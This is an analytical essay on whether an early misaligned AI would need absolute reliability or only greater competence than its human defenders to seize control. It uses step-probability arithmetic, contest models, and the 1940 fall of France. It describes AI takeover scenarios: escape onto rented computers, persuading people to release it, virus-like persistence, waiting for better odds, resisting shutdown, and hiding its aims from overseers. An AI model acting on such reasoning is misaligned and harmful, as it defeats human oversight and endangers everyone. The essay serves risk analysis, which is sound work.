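# Whether a misaligned AI must be reliable, or only more competent than the humans defending against it

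## Why strategic skill is hard to learn without feedback

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems would gain lasting control over human affairs against the wishes of the people who built and use them. AI safety researchers disagree about how likely this is, and part of the disagreement is about skill. Taking power from a whole civilisation would be hard to do well, and no AI has ever done it.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to work on its software and gives it broad access to its computers. Training has left the system with an aim that nobody intended, and it starts on a plan to escape human control. It has never carried out such a plan, and it has no record of an earlier system succeeding at one. Its opponents are the company's security staff, the firm that rents the company its computers, a government agency or two, and perhaps eventually an army, none of which has ever had to stop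 an AI from seizing power. Some people conclude that the system would bungle its first attempt, while others point out that its opponents would be on their first attempt too.

A *misaligned AI* pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A *takeover attempt* is an effort by one or more AI systems to gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a position in which AI systems could, roughly, kill or disempower all humans if they tried. A system might attempt a takeover without this advantage because it misjudged its chances or because waiting looked worse. The *defenders* are the companies, agencies, governments and individuals who would have to notice the attempt and stop it.

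*Strategic competence* is skill at reaching a goal while other agents respond and resist. It includes anticipating what others will do, allocating resources, and revising the plan when the opening moves fail. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish it from the ability to solve technical problems. A system can excel at mathematics or programming but have little strategic competence. They add that an AI with none could still do great harm, since a large enough error can cause such harm without a plan to overcome human opposition.

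### Reality corrects mistakes of skill

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argued that a faulty training process can produce a system that is competent but has the wrong aims. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. He reasoned that many different training tasks teach the same general lessons about accurate and useful thinking because one logical structure underlies them all, much as the same arithmetic underlies every case of counting apples. Training therefore pulls a system towards general competence from many starting points, which he compared to things sliding into a well. He called the purpose for which the system uses its competence a "free parameter", since no comparable pull draws it towards the aims its developers had in mind.

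Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, described the mechanism in a passage that Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. When a system holds a false belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training adjusts whatever produced the error. A wrong aim produces no failed prediction, so training cannot distinguish the intended aim from another that leads to the same good behavior in the cases the developers test.

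Soares draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors for leaving descendants, but this produced creatures that eat from hunger and have sex for pleasure. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, their abilities carried over to situations their ancestors never met, such as landing on the moon, but their behaviour became less tied to leaving descendants, and they invented condoms. He also describes a fictional company that uses games and simulations to train its system to follow instructions in English and to let certain characters remove it from play, as practice for accepting shutdown. This works until the system begins to perform far outside the settings of its training, a moment he calls the "sharp left turn". The system keeps its general skill but stops accepting shutdown, because a system with almost any aim will achieve more of it by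 staying in operation.

One species is weak evidence for a general law about learning, and the fictional company only illustrates the claim. Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks evolution is a loose analogy for AI training. He also describes a contrary argument by Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, who argue that people usually find it easier to know what they want than to bring it about. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, can still object to one. Developers who can instil preferences in a system could therefore instil preferences about things far beyond its present abilities. Byrnes replies that this works only if the preferences survive all the new ideas and options the system discovers for itself, and he leans towards pessimism. Soares concedes that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence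 he expects has already arrived.

An AI may have difficulty becoming skilled at takeover, because it gets real feedback on a plan only by carrying it out. A system in training can write ten thousand programs and learn which of them run, but it cannot attempt to seize power ten thousand times. Soares does not expect this to matter much. He thinks an AI could master whole fields "without needing explicit training for its most skilled feats", as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. But the example also supports the importance of feedback, since the engineers needed to test their rockets, many of which exploded.

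### Experiment and discernment

Byrnes distinguishes between judging an idea by experiment, against new evidence from outside, and judging it by discernment, which means considering whether it is plausible, consistent with itself and consistent with what people already know. Evolution works only by experiment, while mathematicians have worked largely by discernment. Byrnes writes that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out with more mathematics than they took in. Discernment also improves with use, even where nobody can look up the right answer.

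Developers can train an AI system most directly when there is an outside check on its results. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess through self-play, using a built-in simulator and checkmate detector that gave every game an indisputable result. Proof-checking software such as Lean provides the same kind of check in formal mathematics. Byrnes lists military strategy, along with law, macroeconomics and running a business, among the fields that have no such check. A programmer can build a simulated war with a clear winner, but the simulation's rules determine who wins, and skill at such games may not carry over to real conflict.

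Byrnes imagines a cynic objecting that these fields have made no progress in fifty years, and that armies drop outdated strategies only after repeated catastrophes. He thinks the objection has some truth but is much too strong. He compares experiment to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, since someone has to decide which evidence is worth gathering and what it means. Some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others with the same amount of measurement. When he wrote, he thought the AI models then available could not yet judge and build on their own ideas in this open-ended way without people, but he expected later ones to do so.

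If he is right, a system with excellent discernment could plan well after very few trials, which is the main weakness of any argument from lack of practice. But discernment is also limited in strategy, where its mistakes are harder to detect than in science. Measurements usually expose a wrong scientific theory eventually, even if everyone found it convincing, whereas nothing may expose a wrong theory about how governments respond to an AI attack until the attack happens.

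### Two conditions for trusting an expert

*Feedback* is information about whether a decision worked, which a person, an institution or a training process can use to improve. Strategic decisions provide very little of it. Wars and national emergencies are rare, and most of the people who would have to handle one have never done so. The results also come late. The quality of a peacetime choice about what to build may only become clear a decade later, after the person who made it has retired. Results are also ambiguous, because a side can win with a bad plan or lose with a good one, and nobody can rerun the event with a different choice.

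Past experience also becomes less useful because opponents study the same event and change their methods. Yudkowsky (2026) points out in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that France in 1940 was fighting Germany for the second time in a generation, but for the first time with the technology of the Second World War. The Maginot Line, France's chain of forts along the German border, had faced no real invasion before the one that defeated France.

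Feedback can be poor outside war too. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay from a publication on business expertise, retells the psychologist Robin Hogarth's example of emergency-room doctors, who rarely see the outcome of a treatment because other doctors take over the follow-up. Disease has regularities that these doctors could learn if the hospital sent the outcomes back to them. Defenders could in principle learn the same way from the smaller incidents they handle, but a takeover that has not happened has no outcome to learn from.

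In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) asked when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career studying where confident judgement goes wrong, and Klein had studied experts whose quick judgements go right. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular, meaning that the cues the expert can pick up have a stable relation to what happens next, and the expert has had prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is sound.

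A firefighter meets both conditions. The fire commanders Klein studied usually considered a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw trouble. More than a decade of real and imagined fires had taught them how flames spread and how to recognize the signs that a house is about to collapse. But that experience might not have prepared them for a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding.

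Even years of diligent practice can't teach someone to pick stocks, because share prices lack regular patterns to learn. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. A lucky run can still make a stock picker more confident.

Kahneman and Klein class warfare with poker as an environment that is both regular and uncertain, where the best moves reliably improve the chances of success but don't guarantee it. Strategic skill in war can therefore be learned in principle, but generals get few chances to learn it. A poker player sees thousands of hands, while a general may command in one major war or in none. Kahneman and Klein don't spell this out for generals, but it follows from their conditions for acquiring skill. The problem is less severe for the smaller decisions of a campaign, which come often enough to teach something, and researchers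 have found that Klein's account of fire commanders also holds for military command and control.

A takeover may or may not resemble war. If it did, skill would matter, and neither side would have had the chance to acquire much. But Kahneman and Klein class long-term political developments, like share prices, as things nobody can usefully predict. The outcome of a plan that depended on how dozens of governments would behave over several years might also be unpredictable in this way. In that case, practice would help anyone little, superior intelligence perhaps not much more, and luck would matter a great deal.

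Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, meaning judgement without deliberate reasoning, while an AI's plan might rest on long calculation. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals with mechanical rules. The rules did better in about half of the studies, and the professionals did better in only eight. Much of the rules' advantage came from applying weak cues consistently. But building such a rule requires a set of similar past cases and a dependable measure of success, and neither is available for takeovers.

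### Beginners on both sides

Strategic skill needs practice with feedback, and no AI has practised taking over, so an early attempt would probably contain serious mistakes. Those mistakes would stop the attempt only if people noticed them and acted in time, which is doubtful because people have had no practice defending against a takeover either. This weakens the argument some people make that a misaligned AI's inexperience makes it less dangerous than its general abilities suggest.

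Human defenders have experience with hackers, spies and fraudsters. Some of it may carry over, but it may also mislead them. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals who are expert in one task can carry their confidence into a neighbouring one where they have no real skill. An AI that has had quick, clear feedback on programming and none on outwitting a government could make this error, and so could a security team that has spent years catching human intruders.

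Much of the dispute comes from two different measures of performance. *Absolute reliability* is the chance that a plan works as intended. *Relative competence* is how well one side performs compared with its opponent. A spacecraft's success depends on absolute reliability, and NASA's Mars Observer failed even though it had no opponent. Winning at chess depends on relative competence, so a beginner who leaves pieces undefended and overlooks simple threats may still easily beat another beginner who does the same.

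Sienicki and Sienicki express AI capability relative to human control as a formula, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at a given time, and C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, constrain and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand and doesn't yield a number. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that control may still be adequate when the gap widens, because the safeguards may have had a margin to spare, and that a gap that has stopped growing may already be unsafe.

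People who think absolute reliability matters most think an unpractised AI would probably fail, because a takeover is long and difficult and could go wrong at many points. Those who think only relative competence matters answer that an AI could blunder repeatedly and still win if the defenders blundered more. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay makes the related point that attackers and defenders each get one shot in a war, yet one side often succeeds. Yudkowsky emphasises who can fail and try again. He argues that people can learn from an AI's failures if they survive them, but if their precautions fail against a system able to kill everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the failure.

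## The view that an unpractised AI would probably fail

The argument that an AI must be reliable in absolute terms to take over starts from the fact that complicated things have faults. A computational physicist who writes as titotal makes this argument in *the first agi will be a buggy mess*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Titotal argues that early artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AIs that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, will contain many mistakes, and that conquering a planet allows very few.

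### Flaws that training leaves in place

All complex software has bugs and all people have blind spots, so titotal thinks we should expect an AGI to have flaws too unless there is a good reason not to. Training removes flaws, but mainly those that hurt performance on the training tasks. Bobby Fischer became world chess champion but held wild conspiracy theories, and no amount of chess would have changed his mind about them. Similarly, a company that builds an AI to make paperclips will fix the AI's errors about wire and machinery, but it won't "debug the geopolitical abilities" of the system.

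No training set exists for "running a secret globe-spanning conspiracy", as titotal points out. A perfect reasoner could read every manual on backflips and still fall over on its first attempt in a robot body. A takeover plan has many stages and depends on large numbers of unpredictable people, so titotal thinks it must contain some "backflip steps", which the system has too little data to perfect but must attempt anyway.

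titotal argues that an AI could not always work out the missing parts by thinking harder, and gives an example from physics. Researchers know the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave, but solving it exactly for even a few atoms would need more memory than the universe has atoms. The approximations they use instead are often good, but more computing power doesn't guarantee that they will become arbitrarily accurate, and eventually somebody has to run an experiment. Other problems lack the necessary information, such as guessing a stranger's password on the first try from a log of their chats. If a takeover plan contains steps like these, the AI has to experiment, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

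An AI could also try to find and repair its own flaws, but it would be using a flawed mind to do so. In titotal's example, an AI that is almost certain the earth is flat explains away new evidence with ever more elaborate conspiracies. But evidence would soon change the mind of an AI that was only fairly sure, so the argument applies better to deep, confident errors than to ordinary ones.

One reader summarised the position as the view that both an AI's abilities and its good behaviour would carry over badly to unfamiliar situations, and titotal accepted the summary. Soares instead expects the abilities to carry over and only the good behaviour to fail.

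The most damaging objection is that companies want to train AI systems in much of what a takeover requires, even if they never train them for takeover itself. These skills include planning strategy, persuading people, finding security holes and running large organisations. One forum reader told titotal that running a multinational company has far more in common with taking control of people than chess has with judging conspiracy theories.

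Another reader, titotal, answered that no human comes close to being the best at all these things, and that AI systems will probably specialise too. The best triathlete in the world, titotal notes, would lose a relay to a team of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner. But a triathlete has one body and limited training time, whereas AI models have tended to improve at many things at once, as they did between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. Specialised AIs could also work as a team. In fact, titotal expects the best AI systems to be groups of specialists under a managing AI, and hopes people could replace the manager if it misbehaved.

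Another reader thought that a capable AI would know its own weak points. It would avoid plans that needed skills it hadn't practised, or manipulate somebody into training it in them. The most plausible route to success, titotal concedes, is a patient one in which the AI gathers wealth and power through a company or small country that believes itself to be in charge. Even so, titotal expects an early AGI to fail, because the plan still depends on many people whose reactions the AI can't rehearse.

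### Starting a takeover and finishing one

A related claim, from online debates about takeover, is that the first AIs able to pose a risk, which will by definition be the weakest that can, may be unusually bad at planning compared with their general ability. Language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of actions, have struggled with plans of medium length and with recovering when something goes wrong. If planning also uses a lot of resources, they will do less of it. A system could then be dangerous because of its skill at hacking, for example, and still handle a setback badly.

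This fits titotal's view that an AI needs much more ability to defeat humanity than to escape and attack it. One of titotal's readers argues that this gap exists partly because the early steps, such as persuading someone through text to let the system out, resemble things the system saw in training, while the later steps don't. The system might therefore keep getting better at starting a takeover without getting much better at finishing it.

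Another reader objects that the gap might close quickly, since AI programs went from beating some good players of the board game Go to beating the best in a few months. titotal replies that Go programs could practise against themselves at machine speed, while self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because freak events keep happening on the road, and that taking over the world would be more like driving. titotal seems right about the difference in feedback, but that doesn't show how wide the gap is. The weakness at planning may also pass, since it belongs to particular generations of AI, and we would have to measure how much current systems still slip on long tasks.

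### If humanity gets one try, so does the AI

Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that humanity must build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, correctly at the first real attempt. One reader asked whether the same curse applies to an AI that attempts a takeover and, if not, why not. If it does, the reader suggested, the AI's first attempt would probably fail.

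NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer, one of the essay's own examples, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours during the eleven-month flight, and that the vapours exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, test chambers on Earth and exact knowledge of the relevant physics, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity. An AI that had rehearsed its takeover in thousands of simulations would face a similar difficulty, because its simulated officials and soldiers would differ from the real ones in ways it hadn't thought to check.

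But having only one try doesn't make failure likely. Yudkowsky himself writes that serious engineers land more space probes than they lose. They attempt only what established science strongly implies will work, and then take enormous care to make it work. His pessimism about humanity depends on the further claim that people understand the inside of an AI about as well as medieval alchemists understood chemicals. The reversed argument therefore has to claim that an AI would understand human institutions equally badly.

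That claim is open to doubt. AI systems are trained on a vast amount of human writing, including histories of wars, coups and police investigations, while people have no comparable account of what goes on inside an AI. Someone on titotal's side could answer that these histories describe governments facing human opponents, not an AI. If such a conflict resembles the long-term political developments that Kahneman and Klein think nobody can usefully predict, more reading won't help the AI much.

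Two other replies under the essay belong to rival views of the problem: that an attacker needs only to make fewer mistakes than its opponent, and that a failed AI may be able to try again. A third concerns what counts as failure. An AI could release a virus that kills everyone and then prove unable to keep its own machines running. The takeover would have failed, because the AI gained no lasting control, but everyone would still be dead. Low reliability protects people best against plans in which the AI needs a working civilisation, or at least working power stations, afterwards.

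### Twenty steps in a row

Much of the argument for this view is arithmetic. If a plan has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the plan, then the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. A twenty-step plan succeeds 12% of the time if each step is 90% reliable, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. For the plan to have a 90% chance of success, each step would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

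A few unreliable steps can make a whole plan likely to fail. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, and an AI is 99% reliable on seventeen of them but succeeds only half the time on each of the other three. Its chance of completing all twenty is about 11%, and improving on the seventeen can never raise that above 12.5%. This is the best numerical argument for titotal's view, because general ability helps an AI little if its plan depends on even a few steps that it can't practise.

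Multiplying probabilities lowers people's chances of success too. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay supposes that developers have a two-thirds chance of getting a single critical AI system right. If they have to do it twice and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 5/9, or about 56%.

One difficulty in applying these sums to a real plan is that nobody has defined a step. Someone can divide a step that works 95% of the time into five that each work about 99% of the time without changing the plan's overall risk. Listing many steps and giving each a familiar-sounding 95% chance of success makes any project look hopeless, including ones that people finish every year.

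The formula also treats the steps as independent, but they tend to succeed or fail together because they depend on the same underlying skill. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be an excellent strategist, which succeeds at every step, or a mediocre one, which has a 90% chance of success at each. Its average reliability per step is still 95%, but its chance of completing all twenty is 56%, because the excellent strategist always gets through and the mediocre one does so 12% of the time.

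The largest omission is error correction. Real planners check their work, notice that something has gone wrong, and try again or find a way round. Let c be the chance that the AI notices a failure while it can still repair the damage, and r the chance that the repair works. The reliability of a step then rises from p to

p + (1 − p) × c × r

If the AI catches every failure and its second try is as good as its first, its chance of success at each step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and its chance of completing twenty steps rises from 36% to 95%. The table gives the chance of completing twenty steps, again assuming that the second try is as good as the first.

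| Reliability of each step | No correction | Half of failures caught | All failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |

Recovering from mistakes can matter as much as getting a step right the first time. An AI that gets each step right only 90% of the time, but always notices a failure and retries the step once, does as well as one that gets each step right 99% of the time and never checks. So the argument that an unpractised AI would probably fail depends more on the claim that early AIs recover badly than on the claim that they make mistakes.

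Correction can also fail. The Mars Observer's leak produced no sign until the engine restarted, so c was zero for the step that mattered. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when, in 1982, engineers sent it new software to manage its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that aimed its antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to fix the error. An AI that lost its access to computers halfway through a takeover would likewise be unable to correct its mistakes.

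An AI could also pursue several plans at once, perhaps a separate one for each country. Two independent plans that each have a 36% chance of working give a 59% chance that at least one works, and three give 74%. But the plans are not independent if investigators who uncover one then look for the others. When a plan depends on secrecy, each extra plan or retry adds a chance of discovery, so the table overstates the chances of an AI whose failures are visible.

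### What more practice would change

Some of these premises would apply to any agent, however experienced: complex systems have flaws, some problems cannot be solved by calculation, and long plans with no way to recover are fragile. An AI that had carried out ten takeovers would still face these difficulties, as human conspirators do. The weakness at planning and recovery also does not depend on a lack of takeover practice, because an AI could improve at both through ordinary work, such as managing long software projects.

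Other premises depend on the lack of practice itself, including the missing training set, the backflip steps, and the errors about governments that nobody has had a reason to fix. Better general ability removes these problems only if skill carries over from neighbouring tasks, or if the AI can reason its way to sound judgement without trials. The objection about multinational companies weakens these premises, since it suggests that the AI will have practised many of the parts and will mainly lack practice in combining them against opposition. That leaves titotal's argument with fewer steps to rely on, though three bad ones were enough in the calculation above.

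Even for those steps, the AI's reliability also depends on the humans it faces. A forged order that fools a tired clerk 95% of the time might fool an alert one only 10% of the time, so an estimate of 95% for that step includes a guess about how alert the clerk is.

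## The view that only the difference in competence matters

If an AI's chance of success at each step depends on the people trying to stop it, we can conclude little from its lack of practice without also considering how well those people will do. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* made this point about war, in which "you just need to botch it less than the other side".

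The commenter saw two main reasons why a single attempt at something might go badly. Conditions may differ from those of any safe test, or the task itself may be hard. Space travel is hard, but an army can win with a poor plan if its enemy has a worse one.

This explains how someone can believe both that humanity will probably fail at its first attempt to build a safe superintelligence and that the resulting superintelligence might well succeed at its first attempt to overthrow humanity. Building the system safely is like launching a spacecraft, while taking power is like fighting a war. The commenter largely shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about building the system safely.

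The commenter also suggested that a war isn't so daunting if a side has a 50% chance of winning before anyone knows the details. But 50% is only the average across all participants, assuming every war has two sides and one winner. That average includes sides with very little chance, such as a village militia attacking an armoured division. So we still need to know which side is stronger, and how reliably the stronger side wins.

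### France and Germany in 1940

Yudkowsky used the fall of France to show that a defender may get only one try. The commenter replied that Germany also had only one try, and its plan "wound up working great".

Neither side had tested its plan as a whole. French commanders prepared for war using the lessons of 1914 to 1918, and from 1929 France built the Maginot Line, with underground supply railways and air-conditioned forts. Yudkowsky thinks these forts would easily have held in the previous war. The fortifications left gaps, including the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills north-west of the main line. The French command expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forest under attack from French aircraft. This would leave time to move troops into position. War games had suggested that the Germans might come through the Ardennes, but the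 high command disregarded them.

Germany attacked on 10 May 1940. Its tanks reached the river Meuse, on the far side of the Ardennes, by the evening of 12 May, and crossed it the next day. A week later they reached the Channel coast and cut off the best Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

Another commenter described the defeat as a race. French planners expected the Germans to advance more slowly than they did, and their own troops to respond more quickly. Only the armies' relative speed mattered, because the Germans would still have reached the river first if both had taken twice as long.

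The Germans also made serious mistakes. Their original plan sent the main attack through central Belgium, where the Allies expected it, and they didn't replace it until February 1940. In the Ardennes their columns jammed the narrow roads, and a heavy air attack there could have wrecked the operation. In late May Hitler and his commanders halted the tanks outside Dunkirk, which helped more than 330,000 Allied soldiers escape by sea. An engineer assessing the plan for absolute reliability might well have rejected it.

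One commenter, relying on the historian Bret Devereaux and on a forum where historians answer questions from the public, objected to the popular story that the French built an expensive wall and the Germans went around it. French planners wanted to avoid another war of attrition along the whole border, so the Maginot Line was supposed to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French field army could meet it in one decisive battle. On this account the forts worked as planned, since a single giant battle, mostly in Belgium, decided the war, and France lost because its field army lost that battle. French leaders had also misjudged what Germany wanted, and did not expect defeat to mean a long occupation of Paris.

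Another reader answered that the mistake about the Ardennes was still enough to lose the war. The corrected story fits the commenter's view of war better than the popular story does, because the French plan was sensible and partly worked, and the French lost through a few errors that did more damage than the German ones. It is also a warning that defenders who mistake an attacker's aims may accept risks they would refuse if they knew how bad defeat would be.

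The Germans relied partly on guesswork, but they could rehearse some operations. The guns of the Belgian fortress of Eben-Emael covered a key bridge, so the Germans developed an explosive that a soldier could carry and trained troops to land by glider and take the fortress by surprise. They couldn't rehearse the whole campaign, and an AI might likewise be able to practise only parts of a takeover.

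One war can't show that unpractised attackers usually do well. In 1914 Germany had also invaded France through Belgium with an untested plan for a quick victory, but French and British troops stopped it at the river Marne, and the two sides spent most of the next four years in trenches. An AI's first attempt could likewise succeed or fail, and we can't tell from these two campaigns how likely each outcome is.

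### Two formulas for a contest

A *contest model* is a formula that turns the strengths of two opponents into each one's chance of winning. Economists use such models to study lobbying, lawsuits and war. The best-known is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock used to study competition for political favours. In its simplest version, if the two sides have strengths A and B, the chance that A wins is

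A / (A + B)

With strengths of 4 and 2, the stronger side wins 67% of the time. If inexperience halves both strengths, to 2 and 1, the stronger side still wins 67% of the time. In this model, inexperience doesn't change the odds if it reduces both sides' strength by the same proportion.

Another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, compared this with a difference form, in which the gap between the strengths matters:

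1 / (1 + e^−(A − B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. With strengths of 4 and 2, the stronger side now wins 88% of the time. Halving both strengths shrinks the gap from 2 to 1 and lowers the stronger side's chance of winning to 73%. Chess ratings work similarly, since a player's expected score depends on the difference between the two players' ratings.

Replacing each strength in the difference form with its natural logarithm gives the ratio form. For example, the logarithms of 4 and 2 differ by about 0.69, and putting that gap into the difference form gives 67%, as the ratio form does for strengths of 4 and 2. So the choice between the formulas depends on what "twice as strong" means. If strength is a quantity, like the number of soldiers or running copies of an AI, doubling both sides may well leave the odds unchanged. If it's a rating of skill, doubling both ratings makes the better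 player a much stronger favourite.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited fights on an open battlefield between well-informed opponents. He thought the difference form suited fights in which the weaker side has somewhere to hide, information is poor, or the winning side gets tired or distracted. In the ratio form, a side with no strength always loses to an opponent with any strength. In the difference form, it still wins 12% of the time against an opponent with a strength of 2, and about 2% of the time against an opponent with a strength of 4.

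An AI takeover would look more like Hirshleifer's second kind of fight, because an AI could hide on computers its opponents don't know about, people live all over the world, and each side would know little about what the other was doing. The difference form is therefore probably the better rough guide, and if so, the general level of skill matters even when both sides are equally unpractised. Neither formula comes with a way to measure the strength of an AI or a government, so we can use them to work out how the odds would change under different assumptions, but not what the odds are.

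Both formulas also give each side a single strength, which leaves out the attacker's choice of where to strike. Suppose the defenders have an average strength of 4 but only 1 at their weakest point. In the difference form, an attacker with a strength of 2 wins 12% of the time against the average and 73% of the time at the weak point. The French army was much weaker behind the Ardennes than in Belgium, and the Germans attacked through the Ardennes. An attacker that can't tell where the weak point is loses most of this advantage, so an AI with poor judgement about institutions might attack a strong point by mistake.

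### How inexperience changes the odds

A shared lack of practice might halve both sides' strength, or it might take a fixed amount of skill from each, for example if both lack knowledge that would help them equally. It might also make the result depend more on luck. When two beginners play chess, the better one can lead for an hour and then leave the queen where the other can take it.

We can represent luck by dividing the gap in the difference form by a noise term, k:

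1 / (1 + e^−(A − B)/k)

A larger noise term, k, makes the same advantage in strength count for less. With strengths of 4 and 2, raising k from 1 to 4 reduces the effective gap from 2 to 0.5 and the stronger side's chance of winning from 88% to 62%. In the ratio form, the same adjustment raises each strength to the power of 1/k before comparing them. The table shows the stronger side's chance of winning in each case.

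| Effect of inexperience | Strengths | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 2 | 67% | 88% |
| Halves both strengths | 2 and 1 | 67% | 73% |
| Takes 1 from each side | 3 and 1 | 75% | 88% |
| Multiplies the noise by four | 4 and 2 | 54% | 62% |

Inexperience on both sides cancels out only in some cases. It can leave the odds unchanged, push them towards even, or help the stronger side. The stronger side gains in the ratio form when both sides lose the same amount of competence, because that amount is a larger share of what the weaker side had. More noise always helps the weaker side, and it seems the most realistic effect of putting two opponents into a kind of conflict that neither has seen before.

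Another commenter reached a similar conclusion by comparing a single game with a series. The odds in a single contest between two intelligent players are closer to 50% than in a best-of-five match. If the stronger side wins 62% of single games and the games are independent, it wins 72% of best-of-five matches. The commenter's example was the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which people catch a misaligned AI called Agent-4 the first time it has to hide its aims from them. They would be less likely to catch it if it could go back to a saved position and try again.

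A takeover might consist of many small contests, such as thousands of separate attempts to break into computers. Luck would then even out within a single takeover attempt. If the stronger side has a 62% chance of winning each contest, independently of the others, it wins a majority of 25 contests about nine times in ten. But many of the contests would probably depend on the same uncertain question, such as whether governments will shut down data centres quickly, so one piece of bad luck would affect all of those. Winning most of the contests may also not be enough if losing a particular one exposes the whole plan.

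People who expect an early takeover attempt to fail usually picture an AI that is weaker than the civilisation it attacks. If the AI has a strength of 2 and the defenders have 4, its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38% when the noise term rises from 1 to 4. The lack of practice on both sides therefore makes such an AI more dangerous than its strength suggests. The same increase in noise protects people against an AI that is stronger than they are by the same margin, cutting its chance from 88% to 62%.

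Noise would also affect when an AI chose to act. Suppose it will attempt a takeover only if it has a 90% chance of success. It then needs an advantage of about 2.2 if the noise term is 1, and about 8.8 if the noise term is 4. A patient system that understood how unpredictable the conflict would be might therefore wait a long time. But it might act sooner if it overrated its chances, or if it expected its developers to replace it soon and decided that a 38% chance was better than none.

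A big enough difference in ability outweighs all of this. One reader gave the examples of playing a single game of chess against a baby and trying to take over an anthill. The ants could in theory bite a person to death, but the person would foresee this and bring insecticide. In the difference form, an advantage of 20 gives a 99.3% chance of winning even with a noise term of 4. The reader thought a superintelligence would have this kind of advantage and current language models would not.

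Another reader found both comparisons poor, because a computer can check every chess move without leaving the game, and an anthill is far simpler than human society, whose reactions are often irrational and out of proportion to their causes. The reader concluded that the first AI to attempt a takeover will almost certainly be unable to predict how people respond. This is plausible, since a system has to be far more capable than people before its mistakes stop mattering, and some system may well try before then. The anthill comparison fits a later AI better.

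Inexperience may also weaken one side more than the other. Suppose the defenders' strength of 4 comes mostly from fighting human hackers and spies, and half of it is useless against an AI, while the AI keeps its full strength of 2. The AI's chance of winning then rises from 12% to 50%. Yudkowsky thinks experience made things worse for the French generals because it made them confident in false beliefs. An AI's wide reading about human conflict may help it, but the defenders own the buildings and the power supply, and they know which of their procedures people actually follow. Which of these matters more is a factual question that can't be settled with a contest model.

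### If both sides fail

The two formulas assume that one side wins. This holds for chess players who agree to replay any drawn game, but a takeover attempt could fail even if the defenders did nothing useful. An AI might copy itself to rented computers, run out of money for the rent, and stop running before anyone noticed it had escaped.

To allow for this, let x be the chance that the AI would complete its plan if nobody stopped it, and y the chance that the defenders would stop a plan that would otherwise work. If these are independent, the AI takes control with probability x(1 − y), and both sides fail with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The table shows the results when the two sides are equally competent.

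| Chance that each side does its job | AI takes control | Both sides fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 9% | 81% |

The difference in competence is zero in every row, yet the AI's chance of success ranges from 9% to 25%. Very capable defenders usually stop a very capable AI, and a very clumsy AI usually fails on its own. If both sides do their jobs only 10% of the time, by far the most likely result is that nothing changes. The middle row is the most dangerous because the AI can often finish its plan and the defenders often fail to stop it. So the commenter's rule about botching it less works when one side's failure is the other side's victory, but it is incomplete when the attacker also has to finish something difficult, because the absolute reliability of the AI's plan then matters too.

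If both sides fail on the day of an attempted takeover, the defenders benefit, because they want to stay in control and the AI wants to change who is in control. Any failed attempt that leaves the defenders in control therefore counts as a success for them, even if they didn't notice it, provided that it hasn't killed a large number of people.

The longer-term answer depends on who uses the time better. France and Britain declared war on Germany in September 1939, and for the next eight months very little happened on the western front. The Allies expected time to favour them, because they could blockade Germany and build more weapons. But the German army had just fought a campaign in Poland, and it spent the winter retraining to correct the mistakes it had made there. The high command also replaced its predictable plan of attack with the one that defeated France.

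In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader thought a war could end in a stalemate that hurts both sides, but at first glance saw no equivalent in an AI takeover. Another commenter described something close to one, in which a language model spreads like a complicated computer virus and stays permanently on many machines. To get rid of it, people would have to search the planet for every computer with enough memory to run it. The AI wouldn't control anything important, but nobody could remove it. It could copy itself, look for money and wait for better software while its opponents improved their security and their tools for detecting it.

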